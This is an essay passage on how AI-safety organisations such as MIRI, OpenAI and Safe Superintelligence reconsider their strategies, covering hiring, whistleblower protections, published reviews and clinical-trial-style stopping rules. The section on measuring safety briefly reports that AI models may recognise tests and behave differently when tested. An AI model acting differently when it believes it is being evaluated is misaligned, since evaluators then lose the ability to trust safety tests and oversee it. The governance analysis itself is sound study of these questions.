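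Shulman's remedy was to choose people "ready to reevaluate as well as to make progress". If a credible team came together, he planned to influence its membership and what information its members saw, and to work hard on building its culture as researchers joined. He also mentioned personality and background checks.

Careful hiring has much in its favour. Rules cannot anticipate everything, and people who don't want to stop can usually find a way round them. Someone who changes their mind readily may also notice a problem that no test was designed to find. Culture is easiest to shape in a team of five, which was about the size of the Singularity Institute when Shulman wrote.

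These people are hard to identify. One participant in the same discussion thought a team of people like him would be very unlikely to build an unfriendly AI, because he knew when he understood something and when he did not. He thought this mattered much more than ability, but admitted that it seemed harder to test. Almost any applicant to such a team would say the same, including those who were wrong. An interviewer could ask applicants for examples of beliefs they had given up, but giving up a belief about history or diet is much easier than giving up a project that provides one's salary, friends and reputation.

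Ability is easier to measure, but it is not clear that more able people escalate less. Białek and colleagues gave their participants a test of numerical skill and the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Neither score predicted how people divided the money, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that the sample showed hardly any escalation. Ronayne and colleagues, who did find a sunk cost effect, report that cognitive reflection significantly predicted who would show it, and that accumulated knowledge or experience also predicted this. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses were no less prone to the effect, although such courses teach people to ignore sunk costs.

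Personality may matter too. Singer and Singer found that people who attributed their successes and failures mostly to outside forces cut the funding of their failing division. People who thought outcomes depended mainly on their own actions split the money about equally between the two divisions, with no visible response to the bad news. Founders of ambitious projects often believe that their own efforts decide what happens, and a recruiter would normally count that in their favour. However, one small literature on personality from the 1980s is weak evidence on which to base a hiring policy.

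A few months after Shulman's exchange with Dai, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that the institute's staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. He expected this belief to make them too selective, favouring people who shared their preconceptions when deciding whom to hire and whose criticism to take seriously. He also expected it to make them slow to doubt themselves, because when outsiders rejected their arguments, they could blame the outsiders' poor reasoning instead of reconsidering the arguments.

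This is a serious objection to Shulman's plan, because the people he had in mind for the team came from a community that had grown up around Yudkowsky's writing. They had probably read the same essays and accepted the same case for building a Friendly AI. They might be excellent at changing their minds about a theorem and still all assume that somebody had to build one.

Karnofsky suggested that the institute look for harder tests of its judgement, such as commercially valuable inventions or endorsements from impressive people with no prior attachment to it. These would test competence better than readiness to stop, since many successful founders are famous for refusing to give up. His more concrete evidence about hiring was the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. He called this a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both. An organisation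 that had trouble screening for honesty would probably find it even harder to screen for open-mindedness.

The institute did listen to Karnofsky. Muehlhauser read a draft of his complaints and replied that he generally agreed they were either correct or not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing. Karnofsky considered this a significant point in the institute's favour and thought the new leadership was an improvement. But Muehlhauser was responding to a prominent outsider whose organisation advised donors. A junior researcher with the same objections would have been much less certain to get such a response.

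One argument for a shared mission is that a team of people who disagree about everything gets nothing done. People who take the danger of AI seriously are also more likely to notice it than people who think it is science fiction. Shulman's method would work better if the team hired for concern about the danger but also included a few people who doubted that the team should build an AI at all. Those people would need to stay on the team and have enough standing to be heard.

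### What happens to staff who disagree

Employees who disagree with a company's direction often leave. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 after disagreements about its direction and went on to build a competitor. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for keeping very capable AI under control, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Departures like these can warn the public, but each one also removes a dissenter from later internal debates, so a company that hired people with varied views can still end up with a more uniform staff.

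If a dissenter stays, their objection has to reach somebody who can act on it. It usually goes first to a manager, who may have approved the work and so may be biased against the objection. The employee can then try a more senior executive, a safety committee or the board. Outside the company, they can go to regulators and, as a last resort, the press. At every stage, somebody can decide that the evidence is too weak to pass on, and the employee must weigh the personal risk of continuing.

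In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, had declined to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would make that choice, so the public could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed.

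Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then reported on company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back shares. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and released most of them from the ban on criticism. OpenAI did this only after a journalist's reporting, which suggests that its internal channels had not been working well on this point. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and one of its founders said in July 2024 that it had stopped doing so.

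OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and he says that this contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that it did and said that he had shared confidential information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and other employees also had to guess. Any who believed Aschenbrenner would hesitate to write to the board.

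In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to make four commitments. Companies would not use contracts to stop people criticising them over risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support open criticism by staff, as long as trade secrets were protected. And they would not retaliate against anyone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

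The last request is the most contentious. An employee who is wrong about a danger could reveal valuable secrets for nothing, or help the less careful developers whom Dai worried about. But a company that can punish every disclosure also gets to decide which dangers the public hears about. The signatories tried to limit needless disclosures by making disclosure a last resort and asking people not to release confidential information unnecessarily. They also explained that existing law was not enough, because whistleblower protection mostly covers reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal.

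California has since partly filled this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly.

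The European Union's whistleblower protection directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Before that, the European Commission had opened an online channel for reporting suspected breaches to its AI Office. OpenAI publishes its internal policy on raising concerns, so outsiders can at least check what it promises its staff.

These protections depend on an employee's job and on what they have to report. The Californian law protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work. A reporting channel also works best for a definite event, such as a concealed test result or a broken safety promise. Someone who thinks that five ambiguous results together undermine the original case for building the system has no violation to report and may not be able to name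 a specific danger. They have an argument about strategy, which their managers can lawfully hear and reject before carrying on.

Staff do not always favour caution. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and many of them had shares whose value depended on the company's success. A culture in which everyone speaks freely can therefore put more pressure on a board to continue than to stop. An employee who wants the company to reconsider is in a much stronger position if the company has written down why it started and when it will review those reasons.

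## Published reasons and periodic strategic review

A strategic review is a scheduled comparison of an organisation's plans with its results. When the people in charge choose a plan, they write down their reasons, what they expect from it, and when they will review it. On that date, they compare what happened with what they wrote, then keep or change the plan and record why.

A written record matters because people misremember their old reasons, usually in their own favour. Suppose a team decides to build a Friendly AI because it thinks nobody careful will build one first and expects to have a workable safety proof within four years. Four years later it has no proof, but it has trained a dozen good mathematicians. The team could easily come to believe that training mathematicians had always been the point. If it had recorded its original reasons, its members would have to admit that one had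 failed or argue openly for a new one.

A team can do all this in private, but publishing the record makes it harder to revise secretly and lets donors and critics make the comparison themselves. Publishing also takes time, may offend people, and could help somebody build an unfriendly AI. Dai and the Singularity Institute argued about some of these drawbacks in 2011, and the institute tried several mixtures of openness and secrecy over the following years.

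### The argument over board minutes

Shulman had mixed feelings about Dai's suggestion that the institute publish its board minutes. He liked the meetings that GiveWell recorded, and thought openness made an organisation more credible and gave it an outside incentive to do well. But a board has to discuss the weaknesses of possible conference speakers, partners and recruits. Publishing those discussions could hurt people and damage useful relationships, and worrying about the audience could make the discussions less accurate. He preferred regular activity reports, public accounts and a published strategic plan.

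Muehlhauser opposed publishing the minutes. He shared Shulman's worry and was also concerned about the time it would take. Minutes would show the decisions without the arguments, most of which took place outside board meetings, so the institute would have to explain every decision at length or face waves of criticism for choices that only looked arbitrary.

Another reader thought published minutes would be worthless, because board members who know that outsiders will read them settle everything important in private beforehand and then hold a meeting that sounds good. This reader advised treating any such record as fiction, except on matters too trivial to hide.

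These are good objections to minutes, but Dai told Shulman that he cared more about the institute's strategic reasoning than its tactics, and would be happy to get that reasoning in some other form. A page explaining why the institute might build an AI wouldn't embarrass any conference speaker. He gave Muehlhauser four benefits of publishing such reasoning: other people might start to think strategically about their own choices, outsiders could point out errors, donors could see that there was good reasoning behind the decisions they were funding, and everybody working to prevent human extinction could exchange ideas more easily.

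Muehlhauser agreed he should explain more and said he was working on it. But he expected to learn more from an hour each with Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Paul Christiano than from spending four hours writing up a topic for casual readers to comment on. He was probably right about the quality of the advice, but both men already took the institute's concerns seriously. A director who picks his own advisers is more likely to hear how to improve a plan than why he should drop it.

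Dai replied that there was a precedent in decision theory, where Yudkowsky had once resisted publishing his ideas because they would take too long to write up. When LessWrong readers discussed the subject, they made significant progress, and some became research associates of the institute. Muehlhauser doubted that discussing strategy would go so well, because most people in decision theory can agree on what counts as a result, whereas nobody may know for five years, if ever, whether one strategy was better than another. He also feared that readers without the background would think he sounded crazy. He mentioned the cartoonist Scott Adams, who found that every blog post he wrote cost him income, even when 90% of readers loved it.

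Then Anna Salamon, who also worked at the institute, admitted that she had made excuses in the past for not discussing the strategy. She had said that explaining it would take too long, or that discussing it would bring no sense of progress. Her real reason was that she wanted to avoid alienating people and starting conflicts whose outcome she couldn't predict. She guessed that this wasn't a good enough reason for silence, though she was unsure.

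This doesn't mean Muehlhauser was making excuses too. But if staff are uncomfortable discussing strategy with sympathetic readers, they will find it much harder to announce that the strategy has failed.

One reader soon gave Salamon's fear some support by writing that her admission was worse publicity than any detail could be, because it forced people to imagine what horrible strategies the institute might be considering. Another reader defended her, arguing that any plan for something as big as superhuman AI would upset somebody, so she would have been about as likely to say this whether the institute's plans were harmless or terrible. That reasoning about probability is correct, but the institute also had to deal with people who reacted like the first reader.

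### The plan of 2011 and the review of 2012

The Singularity Institute published a strategic plan in August 2011 with 20 numbered goals, none of which had a deadline. The goals included solving open problems in Friendly AI theory, securing lines of credit, and giving all staff "temporally defined goals".

A year later Muehlhauser reviewed the plan goal by goal on LessWrong. He remembered hoping to do most of it by the end of 2012. Some of it had gone very well. The institute had helped launch the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate charity that teaches reasoning skills, and had published more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all its earlier years together. But Yudkowsky's books on rationality were on hold, and the board had given up its goal of five independent directors. Muehlhauser thought the institute was a bit behind where he had hoped, largely because it had put so much into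 the new charity.

The institute had done little to estimate the level of AI risk, the goal closest to the cost–benefit analysis that Dai wanted. Muehlhauser pointed to some analysis in a paper and in replies to Karnofsky. Salamon was also working on a simple computer model, but Muehlhauser wanted money to hire another researcher for this work. Over the same year, the institute had run a conference, built a new website and got two to five times as much work a month from its volunteers.

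The review was honest, and outsiders could check much of it. It also shows why deadlines matter. One goal was to use researchers to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, and Muehlhauser wrote that he had never planned to be doing this by the end of 2012. That may well be true, but without a deadline in the plan, readers couldn't tell whether the goal was long-term or had been missed.

One commenter asked for a list, missing from the plan, of what could go wrong in the next year, with the odds, the consequences and the cost of prevention. The harms Dai raised would have fitted naturally in such a list. Another commenter replied that a year was too short, because next year's risks depend mostly on what an organisation did five or more years before. If so, an annual review has to look much further ahead than the results of a single year.

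### The turn to mathematics

The next change came in April 2013, when the institute, now called MIRI, announced that it would do less public outreach and put its research effort into the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). It had taken about three months to decide, spent dozens of hours planning and consulted more than 20 outside advisers.

MIRI gave several reasons. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge had begun to do outreach with a prestige that MIRI couldn't match. A four-person workshop in November 2012 had been surprisingly productive and led to a new probabilistic logic. Mathematicians also noticed this kind of work. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Strategic research often failed to get such attention, because academics had to accept several disputed assumptions before they could take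 an interest.

Anyone could check most of these reasons by reading the results and seeing whether mathematicians turned up. They suggest that mathematics was a better use of MIRI's money than conferences, but have no bearing on whether MIRI should be preparing to build an AI. A member of staff wrote on LessWrong that there was still some chance MIRI would have to try to build one if no bigger, better-funded organisation did.

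MIRI also let critics question its strategy. In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and MIRI (2014) published a transcript. Karnofsky began by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, but that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. He had already interviewed its staff and written a long critique of it, so MIRI's reasons must have been hard to find.

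Yudkowsky answered that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it". He had little hope that, 30 years later, MIRI could hand its results to some unrelated AGI project and make it safe. He didn't think a Friendly AI had to come out of "MIRI's basement", but he thought whoever built one would need to have worked from the ground up with far more concern for safety than any existing project showed. Steinhardt thought that with enough technical research, people could add safety later in the design. Amodei doubted that a component nobody fully understood, such as a visual system, would necessarily make an AI dangerous.

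Muehlhauser's additional reason was that some strategic questions could be answered only by doing the research. For instance, he wanted to know how many of the possible designs close to a Friendly AI would be even worse than an ordinary unfriendly one, and he expected to find out by trying to build such systems rather than by philosophical reasoning. He may have been right. But Dai feared an accident during this kind of experimenting, so a team that needs to build in order to learn whether building is wise has a serious problem.

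The five participants disagreed quite bluntly in the transcript, which is some evidence that published records aren't always fiction. But they weren't making a decision or discussing a colleague's weaknesses. MIRI recorded and transcribed another strategy discussion with Karnofsky in January 2014.

The early reviews of the new strategy were favourable. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser reported roughly as much public research on Friendly AI that year as in all previous years combined. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (June 2014), he kept the strategy for largely the same reasons, with more confidence in them. A review can reasonably end in keeping the plan, but the amount of research shows only that a group is working hard, and is little evidence of whether its work will make an AI safe.

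MIRI later found a better test. From 2015 it predicted how much progress it would make each year in each research area, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), then graded its actual progress. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) has the results for the first three years. In the table, the first number is the prediction and the second is the grade.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
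|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unproved mathematics, and about a world that contains the reasoner | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| How an AI can trust a more capable successor | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Making an AI tolerate its designers' errors | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Specifying an AI's values | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Eight of the 15 predictions were exactly right, and the two worst misses were in MIRI's favour. To its credit, MIRI pointed out that it had just merged some of these categories, which made its predictions for 2016 look more accurate than they had been. However, the researchers were grading their own work, and no outsider could say what separates a 3 from a 4. They also left out research they did not expect to make public in the near future, an omission that soon became important.

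### Research behind closed doors

In its year-end fundraiser, MIRI (2017) returned to an idea from 2015, that it might pursue several research programmes at once. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the new work. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a neural network to reduce its errors. MIRI thought that systems built this way would be too opaque to align, and wanted to find an alternative that people could understand from the start.

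This plan grew partly out of work that the researcher Benya Fallenstein had begun about three years earlier, when nobody knew whether her intuitions would lead anywhere. MIRI now had more money, and the speed of progress in machine learning had alarmed many of its staff. The new work could also use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas the old work had needed an unusual type of mathematician.

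MIRI announced at the same time that it would keep most of its results internal unless somebody specifically decided to release them. It did this partly because it had long worried that published insights could help somebody build an unfriendly AI. It can take years to find out where an idea leads, and an idea kept secret can still be released later. Some researchers had also begun to avoid ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in private discussions where everyone knew that nothing would get out. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time away from improving them.

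These points are hard to dismiss. MIRI also listed the drawbacks of being less open, which were mostly the loss of benefits Dai had hoped openness would bring. Outsiders would give MIRI less scientific feedback, prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support, and MIRI would have more trouble attracting and assessing recruits. It called these drawbacks substantial and expected to face most of them in full.

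MIRI therefore did half of what Dai had asked. It published its reasons for the policy, so people could argue with them, but outsiders couldn't see whether the research was working. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research "to die soon".

At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten researchers in two years, and MIRI (2019) reported that it had gained eight, with a ninth about to start. That target was easy to check, but it measured how much MIRI was committing to its research, not whether the research was succeeding. In December 2019, MIRI wrote that it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results so far, an assessment that only insiders could interpret. MIRI acknowledged in *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) that donors had complained of lacking the data to compare it with other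 charities, which was one of the drawbacks it had predicted.

### From "largely failed" to a new strategy

In December 2020, three years after the programme began, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". According to MIRI (2020), he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the theory was flawed, the team had carried it out badly or the problem was very hard. They gave up partly because they thought that AGI might arrive before work at this pace could be of any use, and that they would do better to look for something else.

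They had nothing to replace it with. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the old work and others explored new ideas. MIRI had already received more than $6 million that year, and it decided not to hold a fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors.

This is the best example in MIRI's history of the readiness to stop that Shulman had wanted. Soares and Yudkowsky had helped devise the programme, hired people for it and defended it in public. The early experiments on escalation suggest that they would have found it very hard to abandon, but they did. It probably helped that MIRI had no investors or customers waiting for a product. It may also have helped that many of the researchers had moved together to quieter places during the pandemic, where MIRI reported that they were getting faster feedback and changing direction more often.

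But outsiders had not seen the research, so they couldn't check whether MIRI had given up too late, too early or for the wrong reasons. If MIRI had published the work, an outside researcher might have found the flaw in 2018. Because it didn't, another might be repeating the same failed experiment now.

MIRI took much longer to find its next strategy. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its views, changed course in 2023, and explained the change in January 2024. MIRI (2024) wrote that its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that aim, and research would probably have a lower priority than either.

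MIRI's leaders had changed their minds for two reasons. First, they had even less hope than before that anyone would solve alignment in time, and some of them found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, more impressive than they had expected. Second, the public and politicians took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader asked attendees for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on an AI catastrophe.

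Outsiders could look at nearly all of this evidence and disagree with MIRI about what followed from it. At least one insider, Lisa Thiergart, did disagree. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and she wanted more technical work that regulators and AI companies could use. MIRI printed her objection in a footnote to the announcement of its new strategy, which few organisations do.

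Probably the best criticism of the change came from a reader on LessWrong, who argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. The reader thought MIRI might be mistaking the limits of its own ideas for the limits of the field. Soares's account of 2020 gives this some support. If he didn't know whether the theory or the team was at fault, he could not infer much from the failure about other people's chances.

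Another worry was that MIRI would lose credibility if it insisted that alignment was very hard and researchers then appeared to make progress. People sympathetic to MIRI replied that it should say what it believed, and that everybody should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. This is a good argument for publishing reasons in general, because people can only hold an organisation to beliefs it has written down.

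A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum praised the humility of MIRI's announcement but wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could switch to policy work. MIRI (2024) reported at the end of the year that it was setting up several new teams and had just over two years of reserves.

As of 2026, MIRI's leaders still want a halt, and they have turned against the idea on which Yudkowsky founded the organisation's Friendly AI project. In a video that appeared in 2011, he said that the institute's mission was to build a Friendly AI, because somebody had to do it. In 2025, he and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website has a page called *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, which answers no on the grounds that AI researchers understand their systems so poorly that it doesn't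 matter whether good or bad people build a superintelligence.

### Whether the review came too late

MIRI has a good record of abandoning plans. Within a few years of its founding, it gave up trying to speed up AI. It then dropped most of its outreach in 2013, its main research programme in 2020 and its focus on research in 2023. MIRI has said that if one of its typical beliefs turned out to be wrong, "we should just ditch" it and move on.

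Dai returned to the subject on LessWrong in 2025 and took a much less favourable view, arguing that MIRI's plan of around 2013, "to build a world-altering Friendly AI", had been bad from the start. He said he had been arguing against it since 2004.

Dai's main complaint was that nobody could have caught the builders' mistakes. Designing a Friendly AI would mean settling difficult philosophical questions, and Yudkowsky had once written that he was willing to try to solve them all himself. Dai had asked him how others would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. Dai said he would be more comfortable with a design that thousands of world-class researchers had examined for years or decades, as cryptographers do with a proposed public standard, though he would still worry about unknown problems. MIRI could not have offered this because it believed it had to work quickly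 and in secret.

If Dai is right, regular reviews alone would not have made the plan safe, because a small, secretive team that checks its own philosophy every year brings the same blind spots each time.

One commenter defended part of the old thinking, saying that nobody should build an AGI, but that if somebody was going to do it anyway, it might be right for a group with a real method of alignment to do it first. Dai refused to endorse even this, because people tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil and reckless. He said he would have been more willing to excuse MIRI if, while pursuing its plans, it had at least said that nobody should build an AGI, but he could not remember it doing so.

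The same commenter had joined the field after much of the strategy was fixed, and remembered people aiming for a more limited AI to carry out a specific task. They agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident about finding a solution, but saw no sign that he would have mistaken a bad solution for a good one. An expert cryptographer can know that a code is secure in certain ways, even though many amateurs wrongly believe that their own codes are secure.

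Others objected to how critics described the plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disliked the word "takeover". Another participant distinguished trying to finish first from trying to finish as soon as possible, and argued that even good regulation only gives technical research more time to solve the problem. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had made a related point after the 2017 fundraiser, writing that MIRI had views about what some group should build but was not itself "an AGI shop".

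These replies weaken Dai's case. MIRI never came close to building an AGI, so nobody can know whether it would have launched a flawed one, and by 2017 it may not have been planning to build one. But the replies don't explain why MIRI took so long to reconsider the premise. From 2012 to 2020 its published reviews were mostly about how to make progress on Friendly AI. By 2012 it had neglected its goal of estimating AI risk, which might have led it to ask whether trying to build Friendly AI was too dangerous.

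When MIRI's leaders did reconsider, they arrived at a position close to Dai's. According to another footnote in the 2024 announcement, Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to enhance human minds and let the enhanced humans work out alignment. More than a decade earlier, Dai had warned Nesov that open research on Friendly AI might cause a disaster before such people could attempt the problem.

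Much of what persuaded MIRI in 2023, including GPT-4 and its own years of unsuccessful research, did not exist in 2011. But Dai's argument about undetected mistakes needed no new evidence. MIRI could have published an answer in 2011 and tested it in every later review. MIRI was fairly good at noticing in its reviews when written goals had failed. An organisation that wants to re-evaluate its whole project should therefore put that question on the agenda of every review, because otherwise nobody is likely to raise it.

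MIRI could safely spend 12 years on this question because it had no AGI to launch. A company that trains a more powerful model every few months could do a great deal of irreversible harm in that time.

### Safe Superintelligence reconsiders its plan

Ilya Sutskever has far more money than MIRI ever had, and he has begun to reconsider his plan in public. When he and his co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they said its only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that it would release nothing before then. They explained that a company with nothing to sell in the meantime could protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

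In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether this was still the plan. Sutskever said it had a lot of merit because it kept the company out of day-to-day market competition, but that two things might change it. Superintelligence might take a long time to arrive, and he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world for people to see, since even those who work on AI find it hard to imagine what it will be like. He now thought it more important than before to release AI gradually and in advance.

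Sutskever gave his reasons before the plan had failed, which is better than announcing a change afterwards. Because the founders had published their original reason, anyone can see that an earlier product would expose the company to the commercial pressure they had wanted to avoid. His argument for gradual release is also sensible for harms that people can notice and correct, which is consistent with Gans's model.

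But investors had put about $3 billion into the company by then, and they would presumably welcome an earlier product. When a company's new reasons also favour its financial interests, outsiders should want to see the evidence for them, and Safe Superintelligence publishes almost nothing about its research. Sutskever did not say when he would decide or what finding would settle the question. He was reconsidering when and in what stages to release a superintelligence, but he took for granted that his company should build one.

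## Metrics and stopping rules set in advance

Sutskever could have tied his decision to a metric, a stated measure by which an organisation lets others judge it, or to a stopping rule. An organisation that misses a metric can explain why and carry on. If it carries on after meeting its own stopping rule, it has broken its word, and outsiders can point this out if the rule is public. Experiments suggest that committing to a stopping rule helps managers drop failing products, though sales figures are much easier to interpret than evidence about the safety of an AI.

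### Karnofsky's complaint about feedback

In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky accused the Singularity Institute of "resistance to feedback loops". He thought its strategic plan and monthly updates had made it more open, but he still couldn't find clear metrics it was committing to. Some of its goals were very basic, like designing a new website, and others were very vague, like publishing more papers. He also hadn't seen the institute say it had fallen short and explain what it would change. Muehlhauser's goal-by-goal review, which did some of this, appeared a few months later.

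Karnofsky worried about catastrophe as well as wasted donations. He imagined that the institute had finished an AI, with an apparently airtight argument for its safety that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90%, because he thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted Dai's comment about faulty proofs and thought it understated the risk. He admitted he had no tight argument for his view, so the 90% figure deserves little weight. But his reason applies to any project that plans to find out whether its AI is safe by switching it on.

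Muehlhauser agreed that the institute should test itself with quick feedback wherever it could. He pointed out that this was hard for a group whose forecasts looked 30 years ahead, and he thought inventing commercial products, as Karnofsky had suggested, would mostly distract it. He was probably right about the products. His point about forecasts is weaker, because a group that has to wait 30 years to check a forecast can still write down what it expects to prove within a year, as MIRI started doing in 2015.

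### Why developers measure substitutes

Karnofsky wanted to know whether the institute was making a safe AI more likely, but nobody can measure that beforehand. Testing whether an AGI is safe in the world would mean giving it the opportunities that make it dangerous, and if it turned out to be unsafe, people might not survive to use the result.

Small tests also build confidence slowly. If a system passes all of *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Those tests would also have to resemble the situations the system will meet later, and an AI may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

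So organisations measure something else. They can count their research papers, but this mainly measures effort. They can forecast their own progress and grade the forecasts, as MIRI did, which shows how well they understand their research. Or they can test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. Capability tests are the most useful for a stopping rule because they bear directly on harm and produce results before release. But they show what a model could do rather than what it will do, and a low score may mean only that the testers failed to draw out its full abilities.

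A substitute measure can mislead even when experts trust it. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two such drugs against a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs suppressed. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991) that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, more than double the death rate on the placebo, where 26 of 743 died.

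### How a clinical trial decides when to stop

Researchers took patients off both drugs in April 1989, before that trial's planned end, because a monitoring board saw the deaths accumulating. Medical researchers have had decades to work out how to decide when to stop a trial, and their method is probably the most mature example of a stopping rule.

Before a drug trial starts, its designers write down the outcome they will count, the dates when someone will check the results, and how large a difference between the groups would justify stopping. An independent committee usually carries out the early checks, called interim analyses, while the doctors treating the patients do not know who is getting the drug. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

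Designers who plan to check results several times have to set stricter limits than they would for a single look at the end, because at each look a chance result could be mistaken for a real effect. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers use the usual standard, which gives a useless drug a 5% chance of appearing to work. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as one look meets the standard, the chance of wrongly declaring an effect rises to about 14%. With ten looks, it is about 19%.

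Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming (1979), in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials*, proposed limits that start out very strict and relax as data comes in. If there are *K* equally spaced looks, the limit at look *k* is

*z* = *C* × √(*K*/*k*),

where *z* is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and *C* is a constant that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at the chosen level. For five looks and a 5% chance, *C* is about 2.04.

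| Look | Share of the data | Stop if *z* is beyond | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | ±4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | ±3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | ±2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | ±2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | ±2.04 | 0.041 |

Only an overwhelming result can stop the trial at the first look. At the last look the limit is close to the 1.96 that researchers would use if they looked only once, so the earlier looks make the final test only slightly stricter. Committees treat these limits as guides and also use their own judgement, but their members did not invent the drug and do not own shares in it. They consider side effects and results from other trials, and they often accept weaker evidence for stopping when a treatment seems to be doing harm.

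AI developers have the same problem in reverse, because an unsafe design can pass by luck. The invented test in the earlier calculation caught 80% of unsafe designs. Suppose a team keeps testing an unsafe design, and after each failure makes a change that doesn't make it safer. If the results are independent, the chance that the design passes at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A developer that retests until a design passes should therefore count its attempts and demand a better result each time.

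An AI developer also lacks some of a trial's advantages. It has no control group, its own staff watch the scores as they come in, and the harm it fears most has never happened, so it can't be counted. The developer can still copy the rest of the method by stating in advance what would trigger a stop, how it will measure this, what it must then do, who decides and who may change the rule.

### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

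In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This was an unusual promise for a company. Muehlhauser had said he would rethink the Singularity Institute's goals in three situations, and the promise covers the one where somebody else is doing the work better.

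The trigger is very hard to measure because forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. OpenAI would also have to judge that its rival was careful and had good values. Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over its direction, and companies formed this way are unlikely to think so well of each other. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not assign anyone to make this judgement or set a date for considering it. OpenAI's leaders could sincerely believe in the clause for years without ever finding that it applied.

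### Anthropic's pledge to pause

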